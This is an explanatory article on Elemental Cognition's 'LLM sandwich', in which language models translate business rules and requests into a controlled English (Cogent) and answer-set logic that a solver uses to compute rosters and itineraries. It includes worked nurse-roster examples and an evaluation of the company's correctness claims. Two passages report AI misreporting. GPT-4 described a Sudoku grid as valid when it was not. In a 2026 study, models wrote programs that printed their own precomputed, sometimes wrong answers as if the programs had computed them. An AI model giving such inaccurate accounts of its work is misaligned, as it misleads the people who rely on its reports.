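# Elemental Cognition's "LLM sandwich": language models around a formal reasoning engine

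## What Elemental Cognition built and why

The computer scientist David Ferrucci founded Elemental Cognition, an artificial intelligence company, in 2015. It built a platform for business software that uses large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text, to converse with people. A separate program, the reasoning engine, works out the answer from stated facts and rules. The company calls this arrangement the "LLM sandwich". Ferrucci's earlier career helps to explain it. His doctorate was in knowledge representation and reasoning, the study of how to write down facts and rules so that a program can draw conclusions from them. He later led the IBM team behind Watson, the question-answering system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as his former colleague Irving Wladawsky-Berger recounts.

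The design is a form of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules that a program can reason over. *Generative AI can't shake its reliability problem* (Meyer, 2024) describes the two traditions behind the term. In symbolic AI, which led the field from the 1960s until it stalled in the 1990s, people write the rules and a program applies them, as in the expert systems of the 1980s. A neural network infers its own rule from many examples, and that rule is hard to write down because it exists only as the combined output of the network's nodes. Symbolic programs are therefore open to inspection but laborious to build, while neural networks handle loose language well but are opaque. Like most neurosymbolic systems in use by the end of 2024, Elemental Cognition's platform is loosely coupled, meaning that it keeps the two kinds of component separate and passes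 work between them.

### Constraint problems

The company aimed its platform at constraint problems, whose solutions must satisfy a set of rules. Examples include hospital rosters, degree plans and the round-the-world ticket sold by the airline alliance Oneworld. Skift's *Oneworld Builds AI Flight Booking Tool with Google and Former IBM Exec* describes a ticket for up to 16 journeys between cities on at least three continents, starting from the traveller's home city, heading either east or west around the globe, and ending at home within a year. *Beyond LLMs* (Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues, 2024), written by seven of the company's researchers, lists further fare rules: minimum and maximum numbers of cities in each region, restrictions on the order of the regions, and very limited ticket classes on each flight.

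Finding a good itinerary under such rules is hard because there are so many candidates, although checking any one of them is tedious but straightforward. A traveller who has chosen fifteen cities can put them in about 1.3 trillion orders, before choosing dates or flights. Until recently most people booked these tickets through human agents, and according to oneworld (2023) they kept doing so even as the rest of the industry moved online.

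Rules like those just listed are hard constraints, and the airline cannot issue the ticket unless all of them hold. A soft constraint is a preference. For example, if the traveller would rather avoid overnight flights, each one adds a penalty to the plan's score without ruling the plan out. An itinerary is valid if it breaks no hard constraint. It is optimal if it is valid and no other valid itinerary does better on the stated goal. If c(x) is the score of itinerary x, with lower scores being better, then a valid itinerary x is optimal when c(x) ≤ c(y) for every valid itinerary y. Several itineraries may tie for optimal.

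Suppose a Londoner wants to visit New York, Los Angeles, Tokyo and Singapore, and the rules allow doubling back within a continent but not across an ocean. Flying to Tokyo, then New York, then Singapore is invalid, even if it is cheap. Flying to Los Angeles, back to New York and on to Tokyo is valid but wasteful, since visiting New York before Los Angeles saves about 5,000 kilometres. Whether the shorter route is optimal depends on the chosen goal. Chu-Carroll and colleagues minimised travel distance for round-the-world trips. When assigning staff to projects, they minimised the time needed to finish them all, and for degree plans they preferred the fewest remaining semesters and the most electives left open.

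### The diagnosis of 2023–24

Software for such problems already existed. Chu-Carroll and colleagues mention the commercial optimiser Gurobi and Google's OR-Tools, which both need expert developers, and note that some organisations still did the work by hand. Language models seemed to remove the need for experts, since anyone can describe a problem to a chatbot. But the company argued that the models of the day, though fluent, did not reliably enforce rules, even rules they could state.

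Its best illustration is a Sudoku. Chu-Carroll and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to generate a valid grid of 16 rows and 16 columns, in which each of sixteen symbols must appear exactly once in every row, column and four-by-four block. GPT-4 described the constraints correctly, then produced a grid that broke them. The first column contained only the symbols 0, 4, 8 and C, each repeated several times. (One standard recipe shifts each row four places from the row above, plus one extra place at the start of every new band of four rows. Without the extra place, the first column contains exactly those four symbols.) In its explanation, GPT-4 nevertheless gave that column as an example of one in which every symbol appeared once.

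For a business, the false explanation is arguably the worse failure. A wrong grid is easy to reject if the explanation reveals the mistake, but GPT-4's explanation described a grid it had not produced. GPT-4 also failed a second puzzle, in which the researchers asked for all the words of four or more letters that contain N and otherwise use only A, I, O, P, R and D. Its answer included "road", which has no N, and described the list as endless.

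A company with a rival product selected these two transcripts, which come from a model that is now several generations old. They show that the failure occurred, but not how often. The company's larger comparison with GPT-4, on the company's own applications, gives a rate. The researchers expected better prompts to help "to a certain extent".

However, they did not expect prompting to be enough. In articles that Wladawsky-Berger summarises, Ferrucci argued that natural languages are ambiguous and rely on shared experience to settle what a speaker means, while formal languages such as mathematics and programming code have a fixed procedure for interpreting every expression. He argued that people invented formal languages because ordinary language was a poor medium for reasoning that has to be correct. Chu-Carroll and colleagues add that a language model stores knowledge and reasons in one statistical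 process, so there is no clear way to trace a wrong answer to the instruction at fault, and developers can only reword the prompt and try again.

Researchers disagree about how far this diagnosis reaches. The company's researchers wrote of "fundamental limitations" in models that learn only from the statistics of human language. Meyer reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, insisted that deep learning alone would eventually do everything. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told *Nature*, in remarks that Scientific American carries, that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods that depend on human knowledge of the problem.

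Yet the case for the company's design needed only the weaker claim that language models made too many errors for jobs in which a single broken rule spoils the result. Oneworld was a customer with such a job. In Google Cloud's customer story *oneworld*, Roger Blackburn, oneworld's vice-president for Europe, describes full conformance with schedules and fare rules as the minimum requirement. The weaker claim is also the one that better models can overturn, so the date of the evidence matters.

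### One request, from words to answer

Suppose the Londoner types the four cities into the Oneworld tool and adds that she must be home within three months. A language model turns her sentence into a formal statement. In practice, this is a set of calls to functions that the platform has generated for this application, covering home city, required stops and latest return date. The reasoning engine already holds the fare rules, which developers wrote in Cogent, the company's restricted form of English, and it has access to a database of flight schedules. It adds her requirements to the rules and searches for the lowest-cost itinerary that satisfies all of them. The engine returns that itinerary or, if none exists, identifies the constraints that prevent one. A language model then puts the result into ordinary English, and she can accept the trip or change a city and start another search.

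The sandwich image comes from an article Ferrucci wrote for Elemental Cognition. Language models are the bread and the reasoning engine is the filling. One slice captures knowledge from documents and experts when developers build an application, and the other interacts with its users. The melted cheese is the formal description of the business, which connects the models to the engine. Ferrucci's central claim is that "the reasoning engine solves the problem, not the LLM". Google Cloud describes the Oneworld tool in the same way, saying that its Gemini models help authors write the rules and phrase the answers for travellers, but the engine generates every travel plan.

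Most of what the company promises follows from this division of labour. If the answer comes from a program that applies explicit rules, the same input should give the same answer each time, and a person can trace the answer back to the rules. Ferrucci also claimed low running costs, since the engine can run on a phone with 8 to 24 gigabytes of memory. But if the language model turns "within three months" into the wrong date, the engine will solve the wrong problem. Bypassing the model partly guards against this. The platform also supports menus and forms connected directly to the engine, and Skift notes that users of the Oneworld tool can pick cities and dates by hand.

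Somebody has to state the rules completely at the start and then keep them current, and Chu-Carroll and colleagues concede that their systems take more work to develop than a prompt does. Symbolic AI has long had this weakness, and the company addressed it by having a language model help draft the rules.

### Applications

The round-the-world tool has the fullest public record of the applications. After initial trials in May 2023, oneworld reported that customers who used it were four times more likely to create a bookable itinerary that met their requirements than those who used the standard interface. By the public launch in 2024, the measure had changed to completed sales. Blackburn told Skift that over an 18-month pilot, the tool's users were five times more likely to buy, and that about 10% of traffic came through it. Skift's reporter found the process time-consuming but relatively painless,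 and ended up with a 175-day trip to eight cities on three continents for $4,560. According to Google Cloud, development and deployment took six months.

The fivefold difference is large, but the reasoning engine may not account for all of it. Customers chose between the new tool and Oneworld's older interface, and those who chose the chatbot may have differed from those who did not. The older interface was also a weak basis for comparison, as the alliance's reliance on human agents suggests. Sales figures do not show whether the itineraries were optimal.

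Chu-Carroll and colleagues describe two further systems. The first, Classpath, does part of an academic adviser's work. It loads a student's transcript and then builds, checks or modifies a plan for finishing the degree, taking account of prerequisites and the courses the university expects to offer. Students can also ask it which minor would suit their plan. The company had deployed Classpath at a university that its contract prevented it from naming. The second system, Projecto, assigns employees to projects. In early 2024 it was still a prototype for one customer.

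ForkLog's *IBM veteran secures $60m for new AI startup* also lists a research assistant, Cora, among the company's products, and includes automating scientific research among their uses. Ferrucci's article mentions this type of work, reviewing pharmaceutical literature to find new targets for molecules or new uses for existing drugs, as well as analyzing investment portfolios. Searching a literature differs from filling a roster because much of the difficulty is establishing what the documents support before any rule can be applied.

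### After December 2024

Ferrucci had left Elemental Cognition by the end of 2024; Meyer reported his departure that December. On 4 December the Center for Global Enterprise (2024), a non-profit that studies globalisation and management, announced the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, a non-profit research organisation with Ferrucci as managing director. The institute planned to work with companies on trial projects, at first in supply chains, healthcare logistics and public safety.

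The platform at the Center for Global Enterprise's Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI sounds like Elemental Cognition's. The announcement describes advanced language models combined with a "deterministic reasoning engine" that makes answers traceable. The institute's team page lists Adam Lally and Erdem Özcan, who appear as a manager and a vice-president on an undated Elemental Cognition leadership page. The researcher who led the technical development of Cogent has also moved to the institute, according to the Center. Samuel Palmisano, the former IBM chairman who chairs the Center, and the investor Jim Breyer, who sits on the institute's advisory board, are both among Elemental Cognition's investors and advisers. This is good evidence that ideas and staff carried over from the company, but it doesn't show whether the institute uses the company's software or has written its own.

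Without a dated statement from after December 2024, it is unclear whether Elemental Cognition still operates, or whether travellers can still use the tool it built for Oneworld. The company's leadership page is out of date, as it still lists Ferrucci as chief executive. The Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI's biography of him, *Dave Ferrucci, Ph.D*, describes the company's achievements in the past tense but doesn't mention a sale or closure.

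## From rules in English to a computed answer

To build an application on Elemental Cognition's platform, an author who knows the rules of the business, such as a ward manager who draws up nurses' rosters, describes them in ordinary English to a chat assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant drafts a formal specification, in Cogent, of the application's facts, rules, constraints and goals. On the Earley AI Podcast's *The Future of Neurosymbolic AI with Erdem Özcan* (2024), Özcan, then a vice-president at Elemental Cognition, likened the assistant to the tools that write Python code for programmers, except that its output is also English. The author can therefore compare the draft with her own words, then accept or change it.

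### Writing the specification

Cogent is a controlled natural language, a subset of English with a restricted grammar and one fixed meaning for each sentence. Chu-Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a nurse-scheduling specification, which defines types and relationships and uses them to state rules, constraints and costs. Özcan talked through a similar example on the podcast. "Nurse" and "shift" are types, the kinds of thing the application deals with. The relationship between them is that a nurse may work on a shift, and the person writing the specification adds that the system should decide which shifts each nurse works.

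Constraints limit those decisions. In Özcan's example, a nurse cannot work more than two shifts in a day, and a department may need at least three nurses on every shift. Costs rank the rosters that satisfy the constraints, and Özcan suggested giving an unstaffed department a much higher cost than a refused holiday. A rule in the narrow sense derives new facts from old ones. For example, an author might write that anyone who works a night shift is resting the next morning. Later constraints could then refer to resting nurses.

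A Cogent program reads much like a programmer's explanation of the problem to a colleague. *Machines as Thought Partners* (Gelfond, Balduccini and colleagues, 2023), a book chapter from the company, prints a nurse-scheduling program twice, once in a logic programming language and once in Cogent. All but three lines of the Cogent version also appear in the logic program, as comments explaining the code.

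The compiler, which translates Cogent into logic, then checks the draft. It detects errors, corrects some of them, and reports any inferences it made to complete the meaning. For example, if the manager requires a charge nurse on every night shift but never defines the term, the compiler might infer that a charge nurse is a kind of nurse and report this. She could then confirm the inference or declare the type herself. But no compiler can detect a well-formed sentence that states the wrong rule, such as a limit of two shifts a day when she meant one. She has to catch that by reading, and Chu-Carroll and colleagues stress that people can read and check each Cogent sentence separately. Sentences that are sensible individually can still contradict each other, and finding those contradictions requires the reasoning engine.

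The company also tried having a language model write the logic directly. In *LLM-ARC* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo translated logic puzzles into code and wrote tests for it. An automated reasoner ran the tests and explained any failures so the model could revise its work. The researchers found the code reasonably good even without giving the model examples. So Cogent's main advantage is probably that the people who have to approve and maintain a specification can read it, whereas few ward managers can read logic code.

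The choice of notation also affects how well the language model translates. Beiser and Penz (2025) argue in *Making LLMs Reason?* that a solver can work from many equivalent notations, so designers can pick the one that language models translate into best. In their experiments, the notation and the supporting context together changed overall accuracy by up to 53%. They recommend meaningful names, such as "Rains" instead of "p1". Cogent also uses meaningful names, but they did not test it.

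### The roster as a logic program

The company built its reasoning engine on Clasp, a solver for answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, a programmer writes rules that describe what a solution must look like, and a solver finds the sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy every rule. According to *LLM-ARC*, the company chose ASP because it worked best for business applications. Hospitals have also used ASP for rosters, and *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes one example.

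A very small roster shows how it works. Nurses A, B and C must fill a day shift and a night shift on Monday and Tuesday, with one nurse on each shift. No one may work both shifts of a day, A works no nights, and no one may go from Monday night to Tuesday day. C is agency staff, so each shift that C works costs 1. In the notation of Clingo, a widely used ASP system that includes Clasp, the whole problem takes a few lines:

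```
nurse(a;b;c).  weekday(mon;tue).  shift(day;night).

% Choice: exactly one nurse for every shift
{ works(N,D,S) : nurse(N) } = 1 :- weekday(D), shift(S).

% Exclusions
:- works(N,D,day), works(N,D,night).
:- works(a,D,night).
:- works(N,mon,night), works(N,tue,day).
:- off(N,D), works(N,D,S).

% Cost: 1 for each shift that C works
#minimize { 1,D,S : works(c,D,S) }.
```

Capital letters are variables, and the symbol `:-` means "if". A line that starts with `:-` has no conclusion, so it excludes every candidate that meets its conditions.

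The choice line generates 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 candidate rosters, since any of three nurses can take each of the four shifts. The ban on working both shifts of a day leaves six pairs of nurses for each day, or 36 rosters. Keeping A off nights reduces the pairs to four a day and the rosters to 16. The next line removes the four rosters in which B or C goes straight from Monday night to Tuesday day, leaving 12. *Nurse rostering*, a tutorial for the constraint-modelling tool Conjure, gives the same example of a forbidden pattern. The last exclusion stops nurses from working on their days off, but removes no rosters until someone records a day off.

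The cost line ranks the 12 valid rosters. The best is A, B, A, B, in order from Monday day to Tuesday night. It has a cost of 0 and is the only valid roster that never uses C.

Realistic programs have the same parts but more of each. *CNL2ASP* (2023) describes an academic tool that, like Cogent's compiler, translates controlled English into ASP. Its nurse-scheduling program covers 365 days and has six kinds of shift, including rest days and holidays. The program's choice line reverses the one above by giving each nurse exactly one kind of shift per day, and exclusions then cap the number of nurses on each shift.

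An answer set in ASP contains only facts that the program supports. Under a rule that a nurse is available if she is not off, the solver therefore treats B as free to work on Tuesday if nothing establishes that B is off. Adding one fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which logicians call non-monotonic reasoning. For a program made up of such rules, the test of whether a set of facts, X, is an answer set first removes every rule that has a condition "not q" where q is in X. It then deletes the remaining "not" conditions and derives everything that follows from the rules that are left. X is an answer set if the result is exactly X. The test also rules out circular support, in which two facts have no basis except each other.

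### From a request to a call

Once the author has finished the specification, the platform generates application programming interfaces (APIs), functions that other software can call to add or remove facts, query the current state of the problem, or ask for an optimal solution. A hospital could connect its leave records to these functions. The platform also generates a dialogue interface from the specification, which Chu-Carroll and colleagues call "zero-shot", meaning developers don't have to supply sample conversations.

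Suppose B types, "I can't come in on Tuesday." A language model turns the message into a call that adds one fact, `off(b,tue)`, and the engine solves the roster again. No one has to rewrite a rule, because the exclusion for days off already applies to every nurse and day. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) describes ASP programs as "elaboration tolerant", meaning that people can extend them with small additions.

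The user may also leave out something the engine needs. In the company's tests, the application queried the engine after every message, and the engine returned an optimal solution, a rule violation or the missing information that prevented a solution. If a nurse asked for a day off without naming the day, the application would presumably ask which day. Chu-Carroll and colleagues report that the language model makes the right calls "with high reliability for straightforward user requests", but they give no error rate for complicated ones.

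### How the solver finds the answer

Before an ASP solver can search, a program called a grounder replaces the variables with every relevant combination of names. The ban on working both shifts of a day becomes six rules, one for each nurse on each day. In the original roster, the choice line becomes four rules and the other exclusions five. This leaves twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether B works on Monday night. Clingo grounds the rules and passes the result to Clasp.

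Clasp starts with whatever follows directly from the rules. B is off on Tuesday and A never works nights, so only C can take Tuesday night. C therefore cannot take Tuesday day, which leaves A. These steps settle half of the roster without guessing.

When the solver can deduce nothing more, it picks a value for an open question and works out the consequences. Suppose it puts C on Monday night and then A on Monday day. All the rules hold, and the roster A, C, A, C costs 2. A common way to improve on a roster is to add a constraint that the next one must cost less. C already has Tuesday night, so the new constraint rules C out on Monday. B must then take Monday night and A Monday day, which gives the roster A, B, A, C at cost 1.

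The solver then looks for a roster with a cost below 1, which would require C to work no shifts. But C must work Tuesday night, and this contradiction does not depend on any guess, so no such roster exists and A, B, A, C is optimal. The solver has proved this without constructing the other two valid rosters, which each have a cost of 2.

Larger problems produce many contradictions that do depend on guesses, and Clasp learns from them. Suppose after thirty guesses about a big ward, nobody is left to cover Friday night. The solver traces the failure back through its deductions and may find that only two of the guesses caused it, perhaps one nurse's Thursday night and another's Friday morning. It records that the two cannot occur together and goes back to the point where this new rule allows a new deduction. From then on it skips every roster that contains the pair, which can eliminate an enormous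 number of candidates at once. This is one of the main reasons solvers can handle problems far too large to enumerate.

Now suppose A needs Tuesday off as well. Only C remains, and C cannot work both shifts, so no roster exists. The smallest set of rules that clash is:

- Both Tuesday shifts need a nurse.
- A is off on Tuesday.
- B is off on Tuesday.
- No one works both shifts of a day.

A standard way to find such a set is to remove one rule at a time and solve again. Removing "A works no nights" still leaves no possible roster, so that rule is not part of the clash. Removing any of the four rules above makes a roster possible. The manager can also compare the remedies. The best roster costs 1 if either A or B gives up the day off, and 2 if C works both Tuesday shifts. Chu-Carroll and colleagues do not describe how their engine pinpoints a clash.

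In the last stage, a language model might write a message to the manager that C will cover Tuesday night. In the second case, the message might be that she must either refuse one of the days off or relax a rule.

The engine also does not keep a new roster close to the old one unless the specification makes that a goal. When B took Tuesday off, the new optimum happened to change only one shift. On a larger ward, saving one agency shift might mean moving a dozen nurses who have already made plans. Researchers study the repair of disrupted rosters as a separate problem called nurse rerostering. An author who wants stability has to add a penalty for every shift that changes.

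### The price in effort and time

Chu-Carroll and colleagues concede that building an application takes more work than writing a prompt, because someone has to find out the rules, settle the exceptions that staff handle by custom, check the draft, and revise it when the rules change. They don't say how many hours this takes, but Google Cloud reports six months for the Oneworld tool, which suggests the scale of a large application.

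The company's materials differ on who can do this work. On its product page, Elemental Cognition tells customers to "skip coding entirely" and promises a model that anyone can read. Chu-Carroll and colleagues call the drafting assistant "developer-oriented" and say it links its suggestions to the Cogent documentation. When a host of the Earley AI Podcast asked about the learning curve, Özcan said that users would have to learn the language but did not say how long that took. He also argued that many businesses could not hire specialists in mathematical optimisation, the usual alternative. The company may well have made applications cheaper to build than they would be with specialists, but it published no measurements of this.

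The other drawback is computing time. Each added shift multiplies the number of possible rosters. With 20 nurses and 84 shifts to fill, three a day for four weeks, there are about 10^109 assignments. Learning from contradictions usually lets a solver avoid checking almost all of them. But no known method is fast on every problem of this kind, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Expansion can also use a lot of memory. A rule that compares every ordered pair of 100 nurses on every day of a year can expand into about 3.6 million separate rules.

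Proving that a roster is optimal can take much longer than finding a good one, so a hospital that stops the search early may have a valid roster without proof that it is the best. In tests on nurse scheduling and other problems, *CNL2ASP* allowed up to 20 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per run. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* cites work on large neighbourhood search, which keeps most of a roster fixed and searches again over the rest. This is often faster, but it does not by itself prove that the whole roster is optimal.

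Chu-Carroll and colleagues call their engine "high performance" but give no solve times, and their workforce test drew on a dataset of only 20 projects and 10 employees. Gelfond and colleagues state that the engine solves the Cogent version of their nurse problem as efficiently as the ASP version, but they give no timings either. The Oneworld tool is better evidence of the engine's speed because travellers used it with real flight schedules. The engine was fast enough for that job, but the nurse problem for a hospital with hundreds of nurses could be much harder or easier, depending on the hospital's rules.

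Two of the company's claims have even less support. One, from Ferrucci's article for Elemental Cognition, is that the engine can run on a phone. This is easy to believe for small problems, since almost any device could handle the three-nurse roster, but the article doesn't say how large a problem the phone could solve or how long it would take.

The same article claims that the company can train the whole sandwich together, including the engine, through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to how well its results score. Chu-Carroll and colleagues describe no such training, and Özcan said on the podcast that the engine does not use machine learning to optimise. Gelfond and colleagues do describe an earlier version of the engine, Braid, which used approximate matching and rules from a machine-learning model before the company moved it towards ASP. The accounts may be compatible,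 since training could change the order in which a solver tries its guesses without changing which rosters are valid. But the article doesn't explain what the training changes or report any results.

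## What the correctness and explanation claims cover

In his article for Elemental Cognition, Ferrucci described the engine's answers as provably correct, repeatable, and backed by a decision logic that customers could trace in full. Chu-Carroll and colleagues wrote that the approach was "guaranteed to produce correct, optimal answers even as task complexity increases". An Elemental Cognition press release put 100% accuracy in its headline.

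Chu-Carroll and colleagues base the guarantee on Cogent, in which every sentence has exactly one meaning. That is a good reason to trust the engine to solve the problem as written, but a Cogent sentence can still mean something other than what was intended.

Let S be the specification, D the data and R the formal version of the user's request. The solver proves that its answer satisfies every hard constraint in S, given D and R, and that no other answer that does so has a lower cost. For this to give a hospital ward the right roster, five conditions must hold:

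- S matches the ward's real rules, written and unwritten.
- R matches what the user meant. If B writes "I can't do Tuesday" but means only the day shift, a call that removes B from both shifts is wrong.
- D is correct and complete. A missing leave record, for example, can put B on a shift.
- The compiler and solver have no bug that affects the result.
- The final message matches the result. The proof is no help if a language model writes that B covers Tuesday night when the roster has C.

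The company has most reason to be confident in the solver. Clasp is long established, and a short program can check that a roster is valid by testing it against each rule. Checking that a roster is optimal is harder, because it requires checking the proof that no better one exists. An application can also avoid errors in the final message by printing the roster directly from the engine's output.

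The conditions on S and R are harder to meet because both require someone to translate ordinary language into a formal statement. The solver receives only the formal statement, so it cannot detect a translation error, which is a mismatch between that statement and what a person meant.

### One misread rule

Take the small roster again, in which A works no nights and each shift that C works costs 1. One of the manager's rules is that no one goes from Monday night to Tuesday day. Suppose the drafting assistant misreads this as "whoever works Monday night is off all Tuesday". In the logic program, the two versions differ by one term:

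```
% What the manager meant
:- works(N,mon,night), works(N,tue,day).

% What the assistant's version means
:- works(N,mon,night), works(N,tue,S).
```

Here `S` stands for either shift, so the second line bans Tuesday night as well.

With the correct rule, the best roster was A, B, A, B (Monday day to Tuesday night), at a cost of 0. It puts B on both nights, which the misread rule forbids. Only four of the 12 valid rosters also satisfy the misread rule. Three of them (A, B, A, C; A, C, A, B; and B, C, A, B) cost 1 each, and the fourth (C, B, A, C) costs 2. The engine returns one of the three cheaper rosters and proves that no roster costs less. A works no nights, so B and C must cover both, and since neither may work both, C has to work at least once. Every step of the proof is correct, but because the rule was misread, the ward pays for an agency shift it does not need.

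This error makes the rule too strict, so the roster is still valid under the real rules. A rule that is too loose is more dangerous. If the assistant had left the rule out, the engine would still have returned the right answer, A, B, A, B. But if A took Tuesday off, two rosters would tie at a cost of 1, and one of them, A, B, B, C, sends B straight from the night shift to the day shift.

The misread rule is well formed, so the compiler would probably accept it and a person would have to catch the error. The Cogent sentence might read "a nurse who works on Monday night cannot work on Tuesday", and a manager who compares this with her own words could easily spot the difference. But she has to read every sentence that carefully, and a large application may have hundreds.

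She could also enter a roster that the ward has used before and ask whether it is valid. The engine would reject A, B, A, B and identify the misread rule. This test works because it comes from the ward's experience, not from the model that made the mistake. The model-written tests in *LLM-ARC* lack that independence, and the company's researchers warned that passing them does not guarantee the intended meaning. In their best version, every program compiled, but about 12% of the final answers were wrong. Some errors arose because ASP has no natural way to state that some unnamed person exists. Others involved rules that relate several variables, and such rules are common in rostering.

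### What an explanation shows

According to Chu-Carroll and colleagues, the engine can produce a full reasoning graph that links a valid answer to the facts and rules that led to it. For an invalid plan, it identifies the violated constraints. *LLM-ARC* describes one way to generate such explanations, in which the program adds the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a minimal set of rules that now contradict each other.

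Suppose the manager asks why C has to work. Adding "C works no shifts" to the misread specification produces a clash between three rules:

- Every night shift needs a nurse.
- A works no nights.
- Whoever works Monday night is off all Tuesday.

The explanation correctly shows how the answer follows from the specification, but it is not evidence that the ward has the third rule. It is still useful, because the manager is much more likely to notice a wrong rule in a list of three than in a list of two hundred. However, she has to ask for it first, and she has little reason to do so if she sees a plausible roster with one agency shift.

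The company offers little evidence of how good its explanations are. Chu-Carroll and colleagues assessed them only informally, and they do not report how many they examined or whether users understood them. They also did not test repeatability systematically, relying instead on their experience that the company's systems always gave the same logical output for the same input, while GPT-4's answers varied even with its randomness settings fixed.

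The repeatability claim is credible for the engine, since a solver with fixed settings should give the same answer to the same input. It doesn't necessarily hold for the whole application, because the language model might turn the same sentence into different calls on different days. A smaller complication is that three rosters tie for the lowest cost in the misread example, and a new version of the solver might return a different one.

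### The 2024 comparison with GPT-4

Chu-Carroll and colleagues compared three of the company's systems with GPT-4, which received the business rules in its prompt. They built 87 workforce cases by choosing projects and employees at random and discarding combinations with no solution. For travel, they took 137 itineraries from the logs of the Oneworld tool, kept the home city and shuffled the rest. For degree planning, they took a valid transcript for each of eight business majors and removed the last one to five semesters, which gave 40 cases. The hardest fifth of cases had the most projects and employees, cities, or semesters left to plan.

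| GPT-4's results | Workforce | Travel | Degree planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans, all cases | 46% | 77% | 10% |
| Optimal plans, all cases | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Valid plans, hardest fifth | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Optimal plans, hardest fifth | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Invalid plans recognised as invalid | 2% of 47 | 75% of 20 | 42% of 36 |
| Recognised plans then repaired | 0% | 47% | 7% |

The company's systems scored 100% on every measure.

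The repair rates count only the plans that GPT-4 had recognised as invalid. Converted to numbers of plans, they mean that GPT-4 repaired about 7 of the 20 travel plans, 1 of the 36 degree plans and none of the 47 workforce plans, or 8 of 103 in total. Elemental Cognition's report on the tests gives a repair rate of 18%, which is the average of the three percentages. The report's main accuracy score for GPT-4 fell from 32% to 12% as problems became harder. This score includes half credit for plans that are valid but not optimal.

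GPT-4 did best at travel, which the researchers attributed to the fact that most itineraries are valid if the traveller finishes one continent before starting the next. When they replaced the fare rules in the prompt with that single instruction, GPT-4's share of valid plans rose from 77% to 84%. The travel test covered only the order of the cities, because supplying GPT-4 with live flight data was too complicated. It left out choosing dates and flights, which the researchers say is where the real complexity lies.

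The repair test also has a weakness, because it only had GPT-4 look for faults in plans that GPT-4 had already got wrong. It included no valid plans, so a system that rejected everything would have scored 100% for detection. If 23% of the 137 travel itineraries were invalid, there should have been about 31 to repair, but the test used 20 and the paper does not explain the difference.

Elemental Cognition designed and ran the comparison on applications it had built. The paper mentions no code tool or solver for GPT-4, so the results apply to a language model working alone. It also does not say who or what judged the plans. If the company's engine supplied the correct answers, a mistake in the Cogent specification would have affected both the plan and the answers used to judge it, so the comparison would not have revealed the mistake.

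The perfect score partly reflects how well the company's systems read requests, since each case reached them in English. But the researchers produced those requests from structured test cases, and they give no separate error rate for reading requests, let alone vague or contradictory ones. Even for requests produced this way, 264 successes in a row are compatible with a true error rate of about 1%.

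### How often language models mistranslate

Independent studies suggest that language models learned to write formal statements with valid syntax well before they learned to write ones with the intended meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that models produced valid syntax more than 90% of the time in temporal logic, a notation for how events follow one another. No study it covered reported a rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

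In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) tested how well seven models translated two sets of artificial logic puzzles into ASP, with no chance to repair a failed program. The translations led to the right answer 54% of the time on average, counting programs that failed to run, and several of the models were small. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, averaged 89% when it had room for a long answer and 48% when it did not. GPT-4o-mini averaged 61% across prompt formats but reached 97% with its best one, so careful prompt design can remove many of the errors.

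Errors in translating real requirements look much like the one in the roster. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models often wrote the if-then relation backwards for a rule that allowed manual override except under certain conditions. Another rule allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while others listened, and the models often formalised only one half of it.

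The best evidence that compiler checks miss such errors comes from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 textbook statements into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced statements that compiled in 87.2% of cases, but two language models judged only 57.7% to be faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 227 were mistranslations. Giving the agent compiler feedback raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the faithfulness check. An assistant that revises a Cogent draft until it compiles could fail in the same way.

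Newer models did far better. Given one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled in 94% and 96% of cases. The judge rejected 54 of these, but a review by two AI models classified only 4 of the 54 as real translation errors. The true error rate could be higher, since nobody reviewed the statements the judge accepted and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. The review attributed another 11 rejections to the textbook statements themselves, which were false, ambiguous or missing context. A ward's unwritten rules are probably less precise than a mathematics textbook, and a translator can't resolve an ambiguity if the manager hasn't decided what the rule should be.

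A model can also undermine the guarantee by solving the problem itself. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, asked three open-weight reasoning models to write programs for scheduling problems and logic puzzles. About 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of their answer from the model's own reasoning. In 19 cases, the model had reached a wrong answer and the program printed it. Of 84 programs that computed the answer afresh after the model had reached a wrong one, 32% were correct.

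When the researchers hid each problem's values until the program ran, 97% of this advance solving disappeared, with no loss of accuracy. Elemental Cognition's platform has a similar separation because the author writes the rules before any particular roster exists, so the drafting assistant has no answer to write into them.

### Newer models without a solver

No one appears to have published a rerun of the company's test with a newer model, and the paper does not include the prompts or test cases needed for one. The closest evidence comes from similar problems.

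*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 planning problems with known optimal solutions. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, found valid solutions to 65% of the problems and optimal solutions (to within 0.1%) to 30.5%. Its results varied greatly by type of problem. In shift scheduling, 85% of its solutions were valid and 55% were optimal. In project planning, which is closer to the company's workforce test, 5% were valid and none were optimal.

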